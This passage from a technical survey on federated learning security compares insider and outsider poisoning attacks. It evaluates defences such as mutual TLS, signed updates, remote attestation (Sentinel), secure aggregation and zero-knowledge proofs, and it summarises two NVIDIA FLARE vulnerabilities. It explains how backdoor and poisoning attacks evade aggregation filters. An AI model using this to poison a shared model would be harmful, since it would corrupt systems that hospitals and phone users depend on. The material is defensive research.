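Temporary exclusion limits this harm without removing it. The detector of Shalom and colleagues would readmit a client around the twentieth interval if it were flagged only in the first ten. If an outsider's tampering caused those flags, the aggregator would discard about ten intervals of honest updates. A shorter exclusion would help this client but let a real insider return sooner. The best length therefore depends on the route, which the aggregator can't determine from the updates it receives. The length matters less for phones, since a phone may take part only once.

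### Attacks that a count of false uploads misses or exaggerates

Selective dropping and jamming, as in *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (2022), involve no false upload, so f stays at zero.

Altering the model that the server broadcasts can raise f, the number of clients sending corrupted updates, from zero to n at once. But f does not measure harm to the clients themselves. A device that uses the altered model to make decisions could make bad ones, even if the aggregator filters out everything the device sends back.

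An attack model that ignores the route can also overstate what an attacker can do. In *WeiDetect* (2025), a defence for network intrusion detection systems, the attacker is an insider who can change the training data of compromised participants but can't interfere with training or alter the resulting parameters, and so can't simply send a value such as −10. The poisoned data must also still work as network traffic.

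A guarantee against arbitrary updates also covers an attacker who can only poison training data, but it may be stronger than the operator needs. Krum and the median can discard much of what honest clients with unusual data contribute, and in the early experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues, plain averaging was enough to defeat ordinary data poisoning by one client in ten. The same applies to an outsider who can only replay old messages. Operators who can rule out stronger attackers may do better with a rule that discards less.

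### Whether insiders are stronger than outsiders

Lyu and colleagues claim that insider attacks are generally stronger than outsider attacks because being an insider "strictly enhances" the adversary's capability. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* and *Federated Learning* reach similar conclusions. The claim has influenced what researchers study. For example, *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024), which is about training search engines, considers only malicious participants and cites the claim as the reason.

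The argument would work if an insider could do everything an outsider can. This is roughly true of a malicious aggregator, which Lyu and colleagues count as an insider, but not of a client, because a client and an outsider can each have powers the other lacks. For example, a hospital in the federation can submit false updates but can't read or change those of other hospitals, while someone who controls their shared gateway may be able to do both.

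*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* makes the same claim about privacy attacks and explains it partly by insiders' better access to information. But the paper also says that clients see only the combined model, while eavesdroppers may intercept individual clients' updates. The explanation therefore applies much better to the server than to a client.

There is some experimental support, but it also concerns privacy rather than poisoning. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) used three-party federations to compare how well insiders and outsiders could tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Insiders did much better than outsiders on two datasets and about as well on two others. Liang and colleagues say that poisoning most commonly happens on the client side, but that claim is about frequency, not strength.

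What a poisoning threat model loses by ignoring the route depends mainly on whether the traffic is authenticated. If it is, an insider can submit a false update and an outsider can't, so the surveys are right in that important respect. The outsider may still do more damage by blocking messages. In a test by Severi and colleagues with norm clipping, blocking seven clients reduced accuracy on the target class more than poisoning from seven clients did, although the attacker could read the traffic when choosing which clients to block.

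If nothing authenticates the traffic, an outsider on a busy link is probably stronger than an insider with one device, since the outsider can read and falsify many updates. The outsider's advantage is greater still if the insider can only change training data. An insider who controls thousands of fake clients or runs an edge server could match or exceed the outsider's reach. No published test seems to compare the two routes with the same model and defence and equally capable attackers, so these rankings rest on reasoning about what each attacker can do.

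## Defences that close one route: authenticated channels and device attestation

Robust aggregation limits the damage from false updates after they arrive. Authenticated channels and remote attestation are meant to prevent false updates, but each mainly defends one route of attack. An authenticated channel stops an outsider from changing messages undetected, and remote attestation makes it harder for an insider to change what a device computes. Neither stops an attacker from blocking messages.

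### Following one update to the aggregator

Suppose a hospital has to send its update over a network that an outsider controls. The hospital and the aggregator first set up a connection with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. Each presents a certificate, which links its name to a public key, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The outsider then can't pose as the aggregator to hand out a false global model, or as the hospital to submit an update. With one-way TLS, which most websites use, only the server proves its identity, so the aggregator would need some other way to recognise the hospital.

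The two sides also agree on secret keys for the session. The hospital's computer uses them to encrypt the update and attach an authentication tag to each piece, so the aggregator rejects the message if the outsider changes any bit. This also protects masked or homomorphically encrypted updates. But the protection ends where the connection ends, which may be at a relay.

The hospital can close this gap by signing the update itself, so that the aggregator can check the signature however many relays the message has passed through. With H for a hash function, which reduces a message to a short fingerprint, and sk for the hospital's private key, the signature could be

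σ = Sign_sk(H(update, number of examples, session, round))

Anything the signature leaves out remains open to tampering. If it didn't cover the number of examples, a malicious relay could raise that number without changing the update, giving the hospital too much weight in the average. The hospital could also include a hash of the global model it trained from. If an outsider had altered the model on its way to the hospital, the hash wouldn't match the aggregator's, and the aggregator could discard the update even though the hospital had trained correctly and signed the result.

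An edge server that adds up several clients' updates has to check their signatures first, and the central aggregator has to trust it to do so.

The round number prevents replay of updates from earlier rounds, because an update from round 11 would carry the wrong number if resent later. The aggregator should also accept only one update per client per round, since a copy resent within the same round would still carry the right number.

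Anyone who can read ordinary signatures can see who took part in each round, which helps an attacker choose clients to block. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* suggests using group signatures instead, which prove that a message came from some member of the group without revealing which one. In a suitable variant, anyone can detect two submissions by the same member in one round but can't link that member's submissions across rounds. An attacker who watches the clients' network connections could still see who is sending.

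After these checks, the outsider can block updates but not forge them, as Lamport and colleagues found for faulty lines and signed messages. A compromised client passes every check, because malware on the hospital's training computer can change the update before the computer encrypts and signs it. Keeping the private key in a protected chip stops the malware from copying it to another machine, but the malware may still be able to use the chip to sign altered updates.

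Signatures make it easier to respond to an insider. If an update with a valid signature is false, the cause is the client, someone who stole its key or the global model it received. The aggregator can therefore exclude the client with much less risk of punishing the victim of an interception.

### What the main frameworks do by default

Most operators rely on a framework for this protection rather than writing it themselves. Flower, NVIDIA FLARE and OpenFL are three open-source examples, and they differ in how much they protect by default.

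Flower encrypts connections only if the operator supplies certificates. *Enable TLS connections*, Flower's guide for version 1.37, tells operators to replace the "insecure" option with the location of a certificate. Connections between some of Flower's own components stay unencrypted unless the operator configures them too, and the guide says these should remain inside a trusted network.

According to Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes*, the server by default authenticates clients by checking a signed timestamp in each request, which prevents impersonation and replay. But the default mode doesn't restrict who can connect, so an attacker could add fake clients. To admit only known clients, the operator has to turn on a stricter mode, which works only with TLS, and register each client's public key.

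Flower's description of its default authentication mentions a signature over a timestamp but not over the update. If the signature covers only the timestamp, an outsider on an unencrypted connection could change the update without invalidating the signature, so the authentication would identify the sender without protecting the update.

According to NVIDIA's *Communication Security*, NVIDIA FLARE uses mutual TLS by default. Each site receives a startup kit with its credentials. The client logs in with them, receives a token and a signature from the server, and attaches both to every later message. Because the client reuses the same token, the token presumably can't be used to detect altered messages, so detection depends on the secure connection. Operators can also choose one-way TLS or no encryption. The unencrypted setting is meant for a server behind a secure proxy, where the operator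 must trust the proxy and separately protect the connection between it and the server.

OpenFL also uses mutual TLS, according to its *InfoSec Overview*. Clients start every connection and never listen for incoming ones, which leaves an outsider fewer ways to reach them. OpenFL's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)* describes an option to disable TLS where the operator trusts the machines and the network. The organisation that hosts the aggregator usually issues the certificates. OpenFL's *Digital Certificates and PKI Requirements* warns that the certificates' trustworthiness depends on how well that organisation guards its private key. Anyone who stole the key could issue certificates to fake clients.

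| Framework | Encryption by default | How the server recognises a client | Who can join by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | No, the operator must supply certificates | Signed timestamp | Any client |
| NVIDIA FLARE | Yes, mutual TLS | Certificate, then a token on each message | Clients with credentials from a startup kit |
| OpenFL | Yes, mutual TLS | Certificate | Clients with an accepted certificate |

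Software flaws can defeat good defaults. Two flaws in versions of NVIDIA FLARE before 2.7.2 became public on 28 April 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes one of them, in the user management and authentication system of FLARE's Dashboard. An attacker without an account could bypass the system's access checks, and the possible effects include gaining privileges and tampering with data. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. An outsider who used such a flaw to obtain credentials would become an insider.

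The second flaw is in FOBS, the component that turns received messages back into data. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) warns that a malicious message might make FLARE run the attacker's code, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8. NVIDIA's documentation describes FOBS as protection against this kind of attack. An attacker who could run code on the aggregator wouldn't need false updates, because they could change the global model directly.

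### Checking a device's software from a distance

In remote attestation, a device's trusted hardware measures the device's software and signs a report of the result, so malware elsewhere on the device can't forge it. A verifier then compares the report with the software state it expects.

How much a report reveals depends on what the hardware measures. Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols*, reviewed 40 protocols for checking groups of devices. Most measure only the memory that holds the program's instructions. Measuring this would expose a client that had replaced its training program, but not one where an attacker left the program intact and altered its data while it ran. An attacker can also make an unaltered program run its instructions in the wrong order. Ahmadi and colleagues knew of only one group protocol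 that checks for this, although many protocols for single devices do.

Attestation also gives an outsider a new target. Some of the protocols treat a device as compromised if its report doesn't arrive in time, even if an attacker has interfered with the message, so an outsider could get honest clients excluded by blocking their reports. Other protocols avoid this by treating an unresponsive device differently from one that has failed the check.

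*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system for federated learning on phones. Phones took part anonymously, so Google couldn't authenticate them through user accounts. Instead, it used Android's attestation service to check that the devices and apps were genuine, which gave some protection against poisoning from compromised phones. This check should also make it harder to enrol fake clients that run in emulators. Bonawitz and colleagues didn't try to stop people from steering a model with many uncompromised phones, which would pass the check because the phones and the app are genuine.

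### How Sentinel attests a training round

A genuine app can still misbehave if an attacker takes control of it while it runs. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhang team that compared 17 defences) describes Sentinel, a system designed to detect this. Sentinel records how the client trained, as well as which program it had installed.

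1. The operator adds monitoring code to the training program. The code tracks jumps, function calls, returns and branches, along with the use of important variables.
2. At the start of a round, the aggregator sends the client the global model and a fresh random number, called the challenge.
3. While the client trains, a recorder inside trusted hardware stores the path the program takes. The learning rate, the batch size and the loaded dataset become read-only before training begins. The model's parameters, the gradients and the loss can change, but only through the proper steps.
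4. The trusted hardware signs the record together with the update and the challenge.
5. The aggregator checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the record with the expected path and the expected use of variables. If it finds a mismatch, it leaves the update out.

If CF is the path the program took, CV the record of its variables, Δ the update and ch the challenge, the signature is

σ = Sign_sk(H(CF, CV, Δ, ch))

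If malware switches the program from its normal optimiser (the code that adjusts the parameters) to one that trains a backdoor, the record contains an unexpected jump. If it instead overwrites the parameters after training, the record contains a change that the optimiser didn't make.

Sentinel stores the program's full execution path, whereas many attestation systems save space by storing only a hash of it. Storing the full path is practical because training repeats the same few operations, and it lets the aggregator stop checking at the first wrong step. The signature also covers the update and the challenge, which protects against altered and replayed messages.

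### Sentinel's overheads and detection results

Zhang and colleagues measured the overhead by training several models on Raspberry Pis, which are small single-board computers. The table shows the results for one pass over 256 training examples, averaged over 64 runs.

| Model and data | Time without Sentinel (s) | Time with Sentinel (s) | Extra memory | Size of record (KB) | Time to verify (ms) |
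|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, FashionMNIST | 15.71 | 18.70 | 0.9% | 118.69 | 6.33 |
| MobileNetV3, CIFAR-10 | 15.20 | 18.23 | 0.3% | 118.69 | 6.21 |
| Small image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 2.08 | 2.44 | 0.3% | 16.49 | 2.66 |
| Text classifier, film reviews | 19.09 | 20.85 | 0.4% | 9.79 | 2.08 |

Training took 9% to 20% longer in these four tests, and the extra memory was negligible. Verifying a report takes 6.33 milliseconds, so an aggregator could check 1,000 in just over six seconds, which is fast enough for large federations.

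The record could become a burden on slow connections. For MobileNetV3, its size roughly doubles whenever the number of examples doubles. If that continued, a client that made five passes over 3,000 images would have to send a record of about 7 MB each round.

Zhang and colleagues ran the detection tests with 100 clients over 30 training rounds. Attackers either diverted the training program to a malicious optimiser or replaced the finished update. The table shows how often (%) the model gave the attacker's chosen answer when each client had data from only half of the classes. Lower percentages are better for the defender.

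| Attack and data | Plain averaging | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted program, FashionMNIST | 18.4 | 99.5 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Diverted program, CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 99.9 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 |
| Replaced update, FashionMNIST | 70.5 | 99.8 | 89.5 | 80.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Replaced update, CIFAR-10 | 67.8 | 99.9 | 93.0 | 69.0 | 26.5 | 0.0 |

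Krum, the median and the trimmed mean did worse than no defence. The malicious updates came from attacks built to defeat Krum, which explains why it failed almost completely. Sentinel reduced the attacks' success to zero here and in the four tests with evenly distributed data.

This is encouraging, but the test favours Sentinel, because both attacks do exactly what its recorder checks for and neither is designed to evade it. The zeros on CIFAR-10 are also lower than one might expect from a model that was never attacked. Sentinel's model was about 64% accurate there, so if its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, it would give the attacker's answer about 4% of the time by accident. The zeros make sense only if the attacker chose an answer that the model rarely gives by mistake.

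Sentinel did well against attacks that aimed to reduce overall accuracy but wasn't always best, although Zhang and colleagues say it was. When the program was diverted and the CIFAR-10 data were evenly distributed, the median reached 68.5% accuracy, the trimmed mean 68.4% and Sentinel 67.2%. In the test with replaced updates, the paper reports 88.5% for Krum on the same data and 84.0% on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data. Both figures are probably mistakes, because no other defence in the paper exceeded 69.0% on CIFAR-10.

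### What attestation can't check

Sentinel's guarantee holds only if the attacker does not control the trusted hardware, the monitoring code or the privileged software that protects the device's memory. On a phone, that software is normally part of the operating system, which someone who has rooted the phone may be able to change. Sentinel therefore seems better suited to stopping malware that exploits a bug in the training program than to stopping a phone's owner.

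Someone with physical access can also attack the hardware, for example by causing faults in the chip. Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel doesn't directly defend against this, though unusual patterns in the record might reveal it. Ahmadi and colleagues describe protocols that assume a physical attacker has to take the device offline to extract its secrets, so its absence can serve as a warning. This could work for sensors that are always on, but phones go offline too often for an absence to be a useful warning.

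Sentinel makes the dataset read-only once the program has loaded it, so malware can't swap the labels halfway through training. But it can't detect data that were already false when loaded. If a hospital employee mislabels X-rays before training, or somebody holds a printed picture in front of a camera, the client trains correctly on false data and receives a valid signature. Zhang and colleagues present Sentinel as a defence against data poisoning, but it protects only against changes made after loading.

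Attestation can still make an insider much weaker. An attacker who has to run the real training program can't boost an update or replace the model, and can only poison the training data. In the early test by Bhagoji and colleagues, a single attacker among ten clients achieved nothing by doing this. A larger group of clients with false data could do more, so a robust aggregation rule would still help.

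### Why secure aggregation gets in the way of filters

Robust rules need to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. If the clients mask the five earlier values, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −10, the aggregator receives five numbers that look random and can recover only the sum of the true values, −6. It can calculate the mean, −1.2, but it can't find the median, clip the −10 or tell which client sent it.

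Under secure aggregation, clients also have reason to check the global model they receive, because a malicious aggregator can send different models to different clients so that the sum exposes one client's update. Sultan, Bo and colleagues (2025), in *RLSA-PFL*, propose a way to detect this using intermediate servers. The clients use authentication codes to check whether they all received the same model, and the check works if at least one intermediate server and two clients are honest. It should also catch an outsider who alters the model for only some clients. If the outsider altered it in the same way for everyone, the clients' copies would still match, and only authentication of the aggregator's message would expose the change.

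One way to combine privacy with filtering is to move the filter into trusted hardware. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, SEAR, in which the aggregator runs inside an enclave. Clients check the enclave by remote attestation before they send it their encrypted updates. The enclave can compare individual updates, but the server's operator can't see them. Another way is to run a rule such as Multi-Krum on encrypted or divided data, but its many comparisons then take a lot of computation.

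### Proving something about a hidden update

A client could also prove that its hidden update meets some condition. It first makes a commitment, which fixes a value without revealing it. In a Pedersen commitment, the client hides a value w with a random number o:

c = w · G + o · H

G and H are public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how one relates to the other. The commitment reveals nothing about w, but the client can't later claim to have committed to a different value. Adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, which suits aggregation.

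The client then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden value has some property without revealing anything else about it. For example, the client could prove that its update has a length of at most 3. A boosted update of length 30 would fail this check, and the aggregator could reject it without seeing it. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* mentions RiseFL, a system that proves constraints on each update in this way.

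A proof of length is much like norm clipping for hidden updates and has the same weakness, because an attacker can still send any false update that is short enough. In the benchmark of 17 defences, limiting length hardly reduced the success of targeted attacks. A proof of length also does not show whether the client trained honestly.

### Proving that the aggregator filtered correctly

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* uses the same tools for a different purpose, mainly to protect against a dishonest aggregator. The aggregator sees every update in full, so the scheme is not secure aggregation. Clients and outside auditors can't see the updates, but they can use the proofs to check that the aggregator filtered and averaged them correctly.

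Each client scales its update to length 1 and publishes signed commitments to the scaled values and the original length. It gives the values themselves only to the aggregator. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates to get a reference vector w̄. It keeps update wᵢ if the cosine similarity between wᵢ and w̄ is at least T, then averages the kept updates at their original lengths. The published proofs cover each of these steps, but don't reveal which clients the aggregator rejected or how many. Hiding the rejections also makes it harder for an attacker to learn how close to the threshold they can go.

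Square roots and divisions are awkward to handle in such proofs, so the scheme replaces the test for similarity with two simpler conditions:

⟨w̄, wᵢ⟩² ≥ T² · ‖w̄‖² and ⟨w̄, wᵢ⟩ ≥ 0

Here ⟨w̄, wᵢ⟩ is the inner product, which is negative when the two vectors point in broadly opposite directions. The second condition is needed because squaring removes the minus sign. With T = 0.9, an almost reversed update with a similarity of −0.95 would pass the first condition, since (−0.95)² = 0.9025 is greater than T² = 0.81.

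The test ignores an update's length, and the scheme doesn't appear to limit length elsewhere for robustness. Suppose five updates point in the same direction, four of length 1 and one of length 50. All five pass, and the average has length 10.8 instead of 1. The proofs would correctly confirm that the aggregator had followed the rule. Adding a limit on length would fix this.

In the experiments, up to 40% of the clients carried out one of six attacks on three classification tasks. Compared with plain averaging without an attack, the scheme lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average. The median lost 2.8 points, Krum lost 4.1, and *FLAegis*, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, lost 1.8. The scheme's tiny lead over the median comes from one task, recognising handwritten characters, and the median lost less on the other two. The result still matters because the median is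 much harder to prove correct, and the scheme provides a proof with little loss of accuracy.

This takes considerable time for large models. The table gives estimated times in seconds for one round. The last two columns are for an optional step in which each client proves that it scaled its update correctly.

| Parameters | Clients | Aggregator's proofs | Checking them | One client's proof | Checking all clients' proofs |
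|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 | 86 | 156 | 168 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 | 84 | 16 | 168 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 | 842 | 156 | 1,682 |

In the largest case, the aggregator's proofs alone take half an hour per round. That may be acceptable for a group of hospitals that trains for 30 rounds, the kind of federation the scheme is meant for, but proofs for 500 rounds would take more than ten days.

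The scheme also makes it harder to drop an update unnoticed. Clients publish their commitments on a record that nobody can edit, and the aggregator's proofs fail if they omit any valid submission made before the deadline. An outsider could still block a client's message from reaching the record, but the client could see that its submission was missing and try another connection.

### Which defence covers which action

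In the table below, "altered upload" means an upload changed in transit, and f is the number of false updates that the aggregation rule tolerates. The TLS row applies to connections that run all the way to the aggregator.

| Defence | False data | Altered training code | Altered upload | Replay | Altered broadcast | Blocked message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
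| Client signature with round number | No | No | Yes, even through relays | Yes | Only if it covers the model received | No |
| Attestation, as in Sentinel | Only changes after loading | Yes, unless the attacker controls the hardware or privileged software | Yes | Yes | Only if the report covers the starting model | No |
| Secure aggregation alone | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Proof of limited length | Limits size | Limits size | Limits size | No | Limits size | No |
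| Robust aggregation | Up to f | Up to f | Up to f | Up to f | Up to f affected clients | No |
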